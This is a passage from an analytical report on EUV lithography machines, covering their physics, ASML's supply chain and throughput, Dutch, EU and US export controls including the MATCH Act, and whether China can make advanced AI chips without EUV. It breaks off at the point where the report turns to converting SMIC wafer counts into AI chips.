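The floor of 0.25 comes from diffraction. A row of evenly spaced lines on the mask splits the light into several beams, which spread further apart as the lines get closer together. To reproduce the lines, the optics have to collect at least two neighbouring beams. If the lines repeat at intervals of p, neighbouring beams are λ/p apart, measured on the same scale as NA, and the optics can collect beams that are at most 2 × NA apart. The smallest possible p is therefore λ/(2 × NA). A line takes up half of that distance and the gap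 beside it the other half, so the narrowest line is 0.25 × λ/NA.

Chipmakers do not usually get that far. In a 2010 talk, Benschop of ASML put k1 at 0.27–0.30 for flash memory, which has very regular patterns, and at 0.40–0.44 for logic chips.

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Limit (k1 = 0.25) | Logic chips (k1 = 0.40–0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 57–63 nm |
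| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 16–18 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 10–11 nm |

Chipmakers have had years to improve their methods since that talk, so the last column may be somewhat too cautious. The eTesters product listing *EUV Lithography Systems* gives a resolution of 13 nanometres for the standard EUV machine and 8 for the high-aperture one, which means a k1 of about 0.32 for both.

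According to the same listing, chipmakers use the standard machines for their 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. A node is a generation of chipmaking, and its label no longer matches a physical size, so the lines printed at the 3 nm node are not 3 nanometres wide.

For decades the industry made features smaller mainly by switching to shorter wavelengths. The first commercial machine of the modern type used visible light of 436 nanometres, according to *Introduction*, a textbook chapter on the history of lithography. After reaching 193 nanometres, engineers tried 157 but ran into difficulties, so they put water between the lens and the wafer instead. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but water lets steeper rays reach the wafer, and *Lenses and mirrors*, from ASML, gives a value of 1.35 for the company's best immersion machines.

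EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light used in immersion machines. A standard EUV machine has a much smaller aperture, but it can still print lines about 3.5 times as fine, so about 12 times as many features fit into the same area. Without EUV, a chipmaker has to print a layer in several passes to get such fine lines.

Chipmakers are only beginning to use high-aperture machines in production. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* that Intel was using them for certain layers of some of its processors. Samsung plans to use them for memory by 2028, according to ASML. TSMC considers them too expensive, Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, and plans to start using them in 2030–2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows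 to expand capacity* (2026). Since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, the standard EUV machine will remain the important one for AI until about the end of the decade.

### Inside the machine

No lamp or laser can produce EUV light directly, and almost every material absorbs it, including air and glass. Much of the machine's complexity comes from these two facts. It works as follows:

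1. A generator shoots tiny droplets of tin into a vacuum chamber. heise online's *EUV Lithography* puts the rate at 50,000 per second in current systems, while ASML's *Our business strategy* gives 60,000 for the latest commercial light sources.
2. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. The droplet flattens first, because a flat target gives more light, and then turns into plasma, a gas of charged particles about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.
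3. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the rest of the machine, where a near vacuum keeps air out of its path.
4. More mirrors direct the light onto the mask. In a DUV machine the light passes through the mask, but an EUV mask has to be a mirror itself, with absorbing material wherever the image should be dark.
5. Another set of mirrors shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer.
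6. A moving stage shifts the wafer so that the machine can print the same pattern again next to the last one. When the wafer is full, the next one takes its place.

The mirrors are among the hardest parts to make. A plain polished surface would absorb nearly all the light, so ASML and its optics partner Zeiss use more than 100 thin layers. Each layer reflects a little of the light, and the spacing makes the reflections reinforce one another. The largest mirrors are a metre across and smooth to within tens of picometres, or trillionths of a metre. If such a mirror were 1,000 kilometres wide, its bumps would be about as high as a human hair is thick.

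Even so, every mirror loses some light. If each one reflected 70% and the light bounced ten times, less than 3% would reach the wafer. Generating the light is also inefficient. heise online says the lasers reach up to 40 kilowatts, and the strongest light sources in commercial use deliver 600 watts of EUV, so only about 1.5% of the laser's power becomes usable light.

Each layer must also line up with the layers below it, and a small misalignment can ruin the chip. In ASML's *Financial performance*, finance chief Roger Dassen writes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree may have huge implications in this work.

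### Why a brighter source prints more wafers

Photoresist needs a certain amount of light energy per square centimetre, so doubling the brightness of the source halves the exposure time. Early EUV sources were too dim to expose wafers quickly, so the machines could print fine patterns long before they were profitable to use.

| | Source power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype, 2010 | 1 watt | Too few for production |
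| Start of volume production, 2018 | 250 watts | 125 |
| Current | 600 watts | 220 |
| Planned for 2030 | 1,000 watts | About 330 |

The first two rows come from ASML's own history of the light source, and the last two come from Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026), which relays a Reuters interview.

Between the last two rows, power rises by two thirds but output by only half, because a brighter source does not speed up wafer handling. Each wafer takes 16.4 seconds at 220 wafers an hour and 10.9 seconds at 330. If exposure time falls in proportion to power and everything else takes as long as before, exposure accounts for about 13.6 of the 16.4 seconds and handling for about 2.7. This split is rough. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, associates the 600-watt source with high-aperture machines, so the standard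 machine may have a weaker source and spend more of its time on handling.

On the same assumptions, the 1-watt prototype would have taken over two hours per wafer. ASML sees a clear path to a 1,500-watt source, according to heise online. That would allow about 440 wafers an hour, which is within the range of 400–500 that van Gerven gives as the eventual figure.

ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts of EUV light in April 2025 but expects a commercial version to take some time. It used a more powerful laser and raised the number of droplets from 60,000 to 100,000 per second. Both 600 watts from 60,000 droplets per second and 1,000 watts from 100,000 work out to 10 millijoules of light per droplet, so the gain came from exploding more droplets.

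Smaller improvements will arrive sooner. Tom's Hardware reports that the next standard machine, due in early 2027, will process 260 wafers an hour. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own, so a government that wants to know how many chips a country can print has to track upgrades as well as machines.

### Why nobody else sells one

Much of the early work on EUV was American. In the 1990s, national laboratories including Lawrence Livermore and Sandia researched it, first with public money and later with funding from a group of chipmakers led by Intel. ASML joined that effort and began developing its own machines about 25 years ago. It delivered its first prototype in 2010, but the light source was not strong enough for volume production until 2018.

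In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and contributed more than a billion euros to its research. ASML then bought Cymer, its supplier of light sources.

ASML has around 5,100 suppliers, which provide about 80% of the materials and parts in its products. Many parts have only one source because EUV components are so specialised that paying a second company to make them often isn't worthwhile. The German company Trumpf supplies the lasers for the light source. Zeiss's semiconductor business, also German, is the only supplier of the mirrors and other optics, and its output limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML's *Strategic report* warns that if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

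A competitor would therefore need more than a copy of ASML's design. It would have to find or create companies that can do what Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer do, then get over 100,000 parts to work together reliably enough for a factory that runs day and night. ASML's dependence on suppliers also gives Germany, like the United States, leverage over the machines, because Germany could restrict the optics.

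Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies that still sell DUV machines, both worked on EUV in the 2000s. Nikon built test machines, but neither company brought an EUV machine to market, probably because of the cost. An EUV programme needed many years of spending before the first useful sale, and the few chipmakers that could afford the machines had put their money into ASML. ASML also had more income to spend on research because it had overtaken its rivals in immersion lithography. Zeiss's exclusive arrangement with ASML closed off the most obvious source of mirrors.

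Catching up would be even harder now. ASML's annual research budget for all its products rose from €2 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025, and totaled €23 billion over those seven years. A newcomer would have to spend on a similar scale for a share of a small market, in which ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025. Chipmakers would also be taking a risk by installing an unproven machine, because their factories lose money whenever it stops.

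Van Gerven lists Substrate, Tau Systems and xLight as companies developing alternatives to one part of the machine, the EUV light source. ASML's progress on power removes one of their possible selling points, so they would have to offer a source that is cheaper, uses less electricity or breaks down less often. China has its own national effort, which reportedly had a prototype by the end of 2025.

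### Upkeep

Buyers still depend on ASML after delivery. Its engineers support customers around the clock, with staff at the factory for routine faults and specialists for particular parts of the machine. An ASML engineer who works on EUV machines in Arizona says local teams solve about 95% of problems and pass the rest to colleagues elsewhere in the region. ASML uses AI to predict failures, but says newer and more complex systems such as EUV still rely heavily on human expertise.

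ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. This figure includes DUV machines, but it gives an idea of how much work EUV machines need. With proper care, the machines can last a long time, and about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. It is uncertain how soon an EUV machine would fail without ASML's service, because there is no public case of a customer having to run one without it.

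### Tracking machines instead of chips

In the third quarter of 2026 ASML received €4.1 billion for 17 EUV machines, an average of about €240 million each. It sold 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, including a few of the high-aperture type. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML plans about 65 standard machines in 2026 and, if two planned expansions go ahead, roughly 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Even that many would not meet demand, and some customers are already asking about deliveries in 2030.

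The main buyers are TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Intel and Micron. Across all its products, ASML earned 38% of its 2025 revenue from two customers.

The most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026). They need a specially prepared factory and regular visits from the company that built them. A one- or two-page list could give the owner and address of every machine made in a year, but nobody could make such a list for AI chips.

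In June 2026, according to IO+, citing Bloomberg, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders that the US government feared an EUV machine had reached China in violation of the export ban. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any part specially designed for one, and pointed to the machines' size and weight. The US government has not published any evidence. ASML has an obvious interest in denying the claim, but an inspector could test it by visiting the few factories that have EUV machines and counting them. There would be no comparable way to check a rumour about a thousand smuggled chips.

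A single machine also matters much more than a single chip. Suppose a machine exposes 220 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and yields 30 large working dies (the last three numbers are invented). It could then process about 77,000 wafers a year, yielding 2.3 million working dies. At two dies per chip, as in Nvidia's Blackwell, that is enough for over a million AI chips, provided the factory has all the other equipment it needs. Inspectors who overlooked one machine could therefore be making as serious a mistake as missing a million smuggled chips every year.

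Parts are harder to track than whole machines, and knowledge is harder to track than parts. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped build the Chinese prototype, and a list of machines would not have included what they knew.

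## How did EUV machines come under export control, and what do the rules cover now?

EUV machines are on a list of goods that need a licence to leave the EU, and since 2019 the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML needs to sell them to Chinese customers. No European law names China or forbids the sale outright. Rules on the older immersion DUV machines came later, and the United States and the Netherlands disagree about how strict they should be.

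### The order of 2018

Reuters reported in January 2020 on how the first Chinese order for an EUV machine was blocked. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell the machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, for about $150 million. American officials then spent months trying to stop the sale. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology. The licence ran out, and soon after the visit his government decided not to renew it.

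The Dutch government could restrict EUV exports without a new law because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 member states agree on which weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) should require an export licence. The EU copies the entries into a list that binds all its members. The current version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), covers any machine that prints patterns on wafers with light of a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, along with its specially designed parts. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The list also includes photoresists made for such short wavelengths and the blank mirrors used to make EUV masks.

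Wassenaar members, which do not include China, agree on a list of goods that need an export licence, but each government decides whether to grant one. A future Dutch government could therefore license the export of an EUV machine to China without any change to the list, although the United States would have legal means to interfere.

### From EUV to immersion machines

When the United States imposed its ban on AI chip sales in October 2022, it also restricted the sale of American tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It barred American citizens and residents from supporting such factories without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

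These rules stopped sales by Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but Chinese factories could still buy many similar tools from Japan and immersion machines from ASML. The United States therefore negotiated with the Japanese and Dutch governments. The three reached an agreement in January 2023 but did not publish it.

Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023. They added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the country's control list, including immersion machines, which Nikon makes. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions. China is not one of them, although the rules do not single it out.

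The Dutch government first had to find a definition that covered immersion machines, because the Wassenaar entry did not. Apart from the limit on wavelength, that entry covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to this formula:

MRF = λ × K / NA

MRF stands for "minimum resolvable feature size". It is calculated with the Rayleigh criterion, using a fixed legal value, K, in place of the k1 that a chipmaker achieves in practice. The Wassenaar entry sets K at 0.35. ASML's best immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their MRF is 50 nanometres. This is above the 45-nanometre limit, so the entry does not cover them. The Dutch regulation sets K at 0.25, the physical limit, which gives the same machines an MRF of 36 nanometres, below 45.

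The new value also leaves out every 193-nanometre machine that works without water, because the aperture of such a machine cannot exceed 1 and its MRF is always above 48 nanometres. The small change to the constant separated immersion machines from simpler ones without naming a product.

The regulation adds a second condition based on overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine can line up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. The first version covered only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Good overlay is especially useful to a factory that has to print a single layer in several passes, as Chinese chipmakers do because they lack EUV machines.

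### When did Dutch licensing begin?

Accounts of the Dutch rules give different starting dates, partly because the government announced them months before they took effect. On 8 March 2023, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion machines, but that the controls still had to become law. The Dutch official gazette, the Staatscourant, published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) on 30 June, and the regulation took effect on 1 September.

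Dutch licensing first covered advanced immersion machines on that date. In practice, this meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*.

In late 2023 the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two DUV models bound for China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The regulation allows the minister to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy, so a licence does not guarantee that a Chinese buyer will receive its machines.

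Then Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the licence requirement to machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, which include ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It took effect on 7 September 2024, one day after publication, which left buyers no time to stock up. The United States had required its own licence for sending these machines to advanced Chinese factories since late 2023, and the Dutch government took over the decision in September 2024.

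The government expected nine licence applications for the newly covered machines at first, then five a year. ASML was sending dozens of immersion machines a year to China, so a single licence presumably covers several machines.

Licensing slowed sales of DUV machines much less than sales of EUV machines. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

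### From a Dutch list to a European one

The Dutch regulation applied only to exports from the Netherlands to countries outside the EU, so moving a machine to another EU country required no licence (Baker McKenzie, 2023). An exporter could in principle have moved a machine to a member state without such a rule and exported it from there. EU law lets other member states adopt a national requirement like the Dutch one, but the Dutch government, in a letter to parliament (Officiële bekendmakingen), doubted that they would do so immediately, because few countries have such equipment.

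Members would usually have updated the shared Wassenaar list, but changes need unanimous agreement and Russia is a member. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes that Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several European states responded with national lists, which differed in wording and coverage.

In 2025 the European Commission added entries to the EU's export control list that member states supported but Wassenaar had not adopted, numbering them in a new "500" series. ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* dates the list's publication to 14 November, and it took effect the next day. The list includes immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, using the Dutch formula. All 27 EU countries must now require a licence to export them.

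Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed the most advanced immersion machines from the Dutch national list because the EU list now covered them. It kept the next class, machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, on the national list.

### How American law applies to a Dutch machine

The United States can claim authority over a machine built in the Netherlands in two ways. The first depends on how much of the machine is American. Normally, a foreign product going to China comes under American export rules if more than 25% of its value is American. In October 2023 the United States lowered that threshold to zero for certain immersion machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. This let it require licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

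The second is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply to a product with little or no American content if its maker used American technology. In December 2024 the United States wrote a version of this rule for chipmaking equipment, controlled more types of tools, and added 140 companies and other organisations, mostly Chinese, to its list of restricted buyers. But it exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries whose controls it considered similar.

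ASML could hardly ignore an American order, because it makes its light sources in California and sells machines to American chipmakers. The rule has much less force against a Chinese toolmaker that has replaced its American parts and has no Western customers. The exemptions reflect the United States' preference for letting its allies regulate their own companies. They leave most decisions on ASML's exports to the Dutch government, as long as the United States finds those decisions strict enough.

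### Parts, upgrades and repairs

More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in China. To limit what these machines can do, governments have to control what ASML supplies after delivery.

Dutch and EU rules do this only in part. They require licences for specially designed parts, and for the software and technical knowledge needed to use a listed machine. But the notes to the EU list exempt the minimum software and knowledge needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine whose export the authorities approved. ASML can therefore explain to a Chinese customer how to repair such a machine, but may need a licence to send the replacement part.

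Upgrades face stricter rules. Since 1 April 2025, the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025) has required exporters to get a licence for equipment that raises the number of wafers a listed immersion machine can process per hour by 1% or more. Small gains add up across many machines. A 10% upgrade to 300 machines would add as much capacity as 30 new ones. The regulation also covers some tools for finding tiny defects and measuring alignment, as well as software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks.

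A complete stop to servicing would go much further. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, and that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If so, a ban on new sales at the end of 2026 would hardly limit those two before about the end of 2029, while a stop to servicing could affect them by 2028.

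These estimates assume that Chinese engineers cannot take over the servicing. Critics of a servicing ban argue that the engineers might take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. They could also use spare parts from stock or from machines they no longer need.

### The rules in December 2026

| Item | List that requires a licence | First required by the Netherlands | Policy on exports to China |
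|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | EU, from Wassenaar | Before the 2018 order | No licences |
| Immersion DUV, overlay up to 1.50 nm | EU | 1 September 2023 | Case by case |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch | 7 September 2024 | Case by case |
| Equipment that raises the output of these immersion machines by 1% or more | Dutch | 1 April 2025 | Case by case |
| DUV machines that work without water | None | Not required | No licence needed |

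The table leaves out American rules, which can still apply to a particular Chinese factory or to the work of American staff. ASML needs permission to export EUV machines outside the EU, including to customers in Taiwan and the United States, but the Dutch government refuses permission for exports to China.

### The MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026, Republicans and Democrats in both chambers of the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to close the remaining gaps. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China, including factories that make only older kinds of chips. Under current US rules, whether a sale is allowed depends largely on which factory is buying and what it produces.

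The countrywide ban is meant to keep machines sold for making older chips from being used to make advanced ones. These machines can print layers of advanced chips, and Dutch and US officials cannot easily see which wafers they process after delivery. But the ban would also affect factories that make chips for cars and household appliances.

The bill would work in stages, as described by Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*:

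1. The US government negotiates with allies to get them to adopt comparable restrictions.
2. It has 150 days after the bill becomes law to determine whether this has worked, and can extend the deadline by up to 90 days under certain conditions.
3. If diplomacy has failed and more delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department must impose restrictions on certain foreign equipment itself.

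The original Senate bill would also have required licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese facilities, and required officials to refuse them as a matter of policy. In effect, this would have banned servicing the machines there.

The Dutch government objects most to the third stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported on 18 November that it had called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. The government wants to keep export decisions at the national level, judge licences case by case, and coordinate with allies voluntarily. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma raised their concerns in Washington. On 25 November Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch aimed to prevent the bill from passing.

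The Netherlands could avoid direct American control by adopting the restrictions itself, but Congress would still have decided their content. The United States has influenced Dutch export controls before. The Dutch government withheld the EUV licence after American pressure, introduced its 2023 rules after an agreement with the United States and Japan, and in 2024 took over a requirement that the United States had already imposed. Dutch critics complain that their government has yielded to pressure for years, even though ASML gives it a strong bargaining position.

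IO+ also reports a concern that the bill could damage trust in cooperation through Wassenaar. Russia can veto any change there, so this is a weak reason to leave immersion machines to that forum. The concern is more serious for cooperation among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, because American officials need Dutch and Japanese help to find out who is buying what.

John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsored the bill, says the Netherlands and the United States have the same security interest. He expects China to use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's work on competing machines. Following the restrictions could also expose ASML to heavy penalties in China, under decrees adopted in 2026 against foreign companies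 that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

Supporters tried to pass the bill by attaching it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 12 November three House committee chairmen jointly called for this. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed in early December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Two bills on AI chips were to go into the same package.

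Eastland reports that the MATCH Act changed during these negotiations, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines but would no longer face an outright ban. How much this helps ASML depends on how often officials grant permission. A licence requirement can have the same effect as a ban, as the EUV case shows, but it also lets a later administration relax the policy without asking Congress.

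In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet passed the defence package. If the president signed it on 31 December, the first deadline for allies would fall on 30 May 2027, and a full extension would move it to 28 August. Chinese factories could buy more machines until the deadline, unless the Dutch and Japanese governments refused licences before then.

### Is there already an EUV machine in China?

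The American claim that an EUV machine might have reached China became public in June 2026, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised it with ASML by April. Jacobs, citing Bloomberg, reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that after the April meeting, ASML circulated a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" among officials in Washington. In it, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that customers had retired, none of them in China.

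ASML also said that it can automatically detect interruptions, unusual behaviour or a lost connection in any of its EUV machines, and that customers cannot move one without its help. If the records are accurate, this is good evidence about working machines, but it is less helpful for the 26 retired ones, because a permanently switched-off machine no longer sends data. An investigator would want to know where those machines are now and what happened to their optics and light sources.

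Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, made a second accusation, saying they had evidence that ASML had shipped Chinese customers special transport equipment and other components for use with EUV systems. They declined to show any records, saying the information was too sensitive, and did not claim to have proof of a working machine in China. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about evidence.

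ASML denies this too. Its statement covers any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for an EUV machine, wording close to that of the control lists. The two sides could be describing the same shipment if it contained something that works with both EUV and DUV machines. Outsiders would need the shipping records to tell whether the two sides disagree about what was shipped or about what counts as "specially designed" for EUV.

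The accusation about components is the easier of the two to believe, because parts are harder to track. If true, it would still be serious, since parts could help China's own EUV programme. But the United States has aired such suspicions before without producing evidence, and Gore-Langton notes that it is unclear why they resurfaced in 2026 or what the administration wanted. The talks with ASML took place while Congress was considering the MATCH Act, so officials who wanted tighter controls had a reason to press the claim.

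## Can advanced AI chips be made without imported EUV machines?

SMIC already makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV machines. It prints the finest layers on immersion DUV machines in several steps, a method called multi-patterning. The chips are slower and more expensive than the ones TSMC makes with EUV, and SMIC still depends on imports because almost all its immersion machines come from ASML. China is developing its own DUV and EUV machines, and its DUV machines are much closer to replacing ASML's.

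### How multi-patterning works

In a single exposure, an immersion machine can at best print lines that repeat every 72 nanometres, twice its 36-nanometre limit on the width of a line. Engineers call this distance the pitch. To get a smaller pitch, a factory can combine several coarse patterns in one layer. With two exposures, it works like this:

1. The factory prints lines at a pitch of 80 nanometres, narrows them, and etches them into a hard coating on the wafer.
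2. It covers the wafer with fresh photoresist.
3. It prints a second set of lines at the same pitch but shifted by 40 nanometres, so that they fall between the first ones.
4. It etches the second set into the same coating, which now has a line every 40 nanometres.

Four exposures, each shifted by 20 nanometres, would reduce the pitch to 20.

The difficulty is aligning the exposures. If the machine places one exposure slightly off, all its lines shift together, so the gaps between them stay the same, but their distance from the lines made in other exposures changes. At a pitch of 40 nanometres, the lines and gaps are each about 20 nanometres wide. If the second exposure lands 2.4 nanometres off, the upper overlay limit in the Dutch licensing rules, the gap on one side of each line shrinks to 17.6 nanometres and the gap on the other grows to 22.4. With four exposures, the gaps are only 10 nanometres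 wide, and two neighbouring lines can each be off by that much in opposite directions, which would close almost half the gap. Lines that come too close can cause short circuits.

SMIC avoids part of this problem with a method that needs only one exposure for the fine lines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and inferred how SMIC made its fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that form the transistors:

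1. SMIC prints lines at a pitch of 128 nanometres, which is easy for an immersion machine.
2. It coats them with a thin, even film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
3. It removes the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls, so the pitch is now 64 nanometres.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with the walls in place of the lines, which halves the pitch again to 32.

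The walls align themselves because they form on the sides of existing lines. But if the film is slightly too thick or too thin, the spacing becomes uneven. The method also produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them to the right lengths, and those exposures have to be aligned.

A standard EUV machine can print a pitch of about 26 nanometres in one exposure, so it could print these lines directly. Without one, SMIC has to run each wafer through many more steps. Every exposure needs its own coating, developing, etching and inspection, and the walls need extra rounds of coating and etching. Each step takes time and can ruin some of the chips. If 100 extra steps each ruined 0.2% of the chips (both numbers are invented), the factory would lose 18% of its output.

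### SMIC's chips and their cost

SMIC began selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes this to DUV machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled from ASML, although many people took the chips as a sign of Chinese progress in lithography.

Huawei's Kirin 9030, launched in late 2025, is made with N+3, the third generation of SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Ahmad and Wagner find that N+3 packs logic about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. Its finest metal wires have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 in Intel's latest processors. Ahmad and Wagner caution against reading much into that comparison, because SMIC's process is more complex and the chip doesn't perform as well as its wire pitch would suggest. The Kirin 9030 is about as fast as a leading Android phone chip from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20% more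 work than Huawei's fastest core on less than a quarter of the power. Some of this gap comes from Huawei's designs, so it overstates the effect of lithography.

Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. It expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be about 20% denser, and TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without printing finer lines. Its first AI chip with this design is due in 2030.

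Information about yields is poor. The American Enterprise Institute puts the yield of SMIC's 5-nanometre process as low as 20%, and its cost 40–50% above TSMC's. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) puts SMIC's wafer cost at up to 50% above TSMC's and its yield at a third of TSMC's. A Korean report reposted on SemiWiki forecast a yield of around 30%. If a wafer costs 1.5 times as much and has a third as many working chips, each working chip costs 4.5 times as much.

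The first two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on press reports from March 2025, when SMIC was still developing the process. Those reports also said that Huawei would use the process for the Ascend 910C, but Patel and colleagues describe the Ascend as a 7-nanometre chip. It is unclear whether "5 nanometres" refers to N+3 or to a later process.

At the other extreme, Sohail, in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, reports a tipster's claim that others dispute. For the 910C, EnkiAI's *SMIC’s AI Chip Strategy 2026* gives a reported yield of 20–40%, without strong evidence. A high figure for one chip and a low figure for another can both be right, because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random, the share of dies without any is:

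yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. The Kirin 9030's die measures about 1.4 square centimetres. If 65% of these dies worked, D would be about 0.31. The same process would then yield 29% for the Ascend 950, whose dies measure about 4 square centimetres, and 13% for the 910C, whose dies measure about 6.65. Actual yields can be higher, because a chipmaker can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to improve the yield.

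High costs would stop an ordinary company, but they are less of an obstacle for China. In Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research says that Beijing can keep funding the industry without worrying about returns.

### How many wafers can the machines print?

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the roughly 90 immersion machines Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million wafers of 7-nanometre chips. It assumes each machine can make at most 2.4 million passes a year, where one pass exposes one wafer once. To reach that ceiling, a machine would have to expose 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year. At that rate, 90 machines could make 216 million passes a year.

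The number of wafers depends on how many passes each one needs. According to the same report, a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a factory without EUV has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them. If it quadruples 12 of 80 steps, the total is 68 + 48 = 116 passes. The calculation below first uses the full ceiling and 80 passes. It then uses half the ceiling and 116 passes to allow for maintenance, slower exposures and more multi-patterning.

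| | Favourable case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Passes per machine per year | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Passes per wafer | 80 | 116 |
| Wafers per year from 90 machines | 2.7 million | 930,000 |
| Wafers per month from 90 machines | 225,000 | 78,000 |
| Machines needed for 45,000–60,000 wafers a month | 18–24 | 52–70 |

"Several million" is therefore too high unless the machines run almost perfectly. But even the cautious case is more than SMIC can use. Patel and colleagues estimated its capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these estimates conservative and exclude the factories Huawei is building for itself.

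Both cases also overstate how many immersion machines SMIC needs, because a factory can print many of the coarser layers on simpler machines. But SMIC did not get all 90 machines. Memory makers and factories for older chips bought immersion machines too, and outsiders don't know how many are used to make advanced logic chips. Still, China has several hundred DUV machines from ASML, so even the 70 in the cautious case would be a small part of the total.

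### From wafers to AI chips

A wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for about 80 dies of the 910C or 143 of the Ascend 950, after subtracting the incomplete ones at the edge. Both chips use two dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 wafers a month, which would give the following output:

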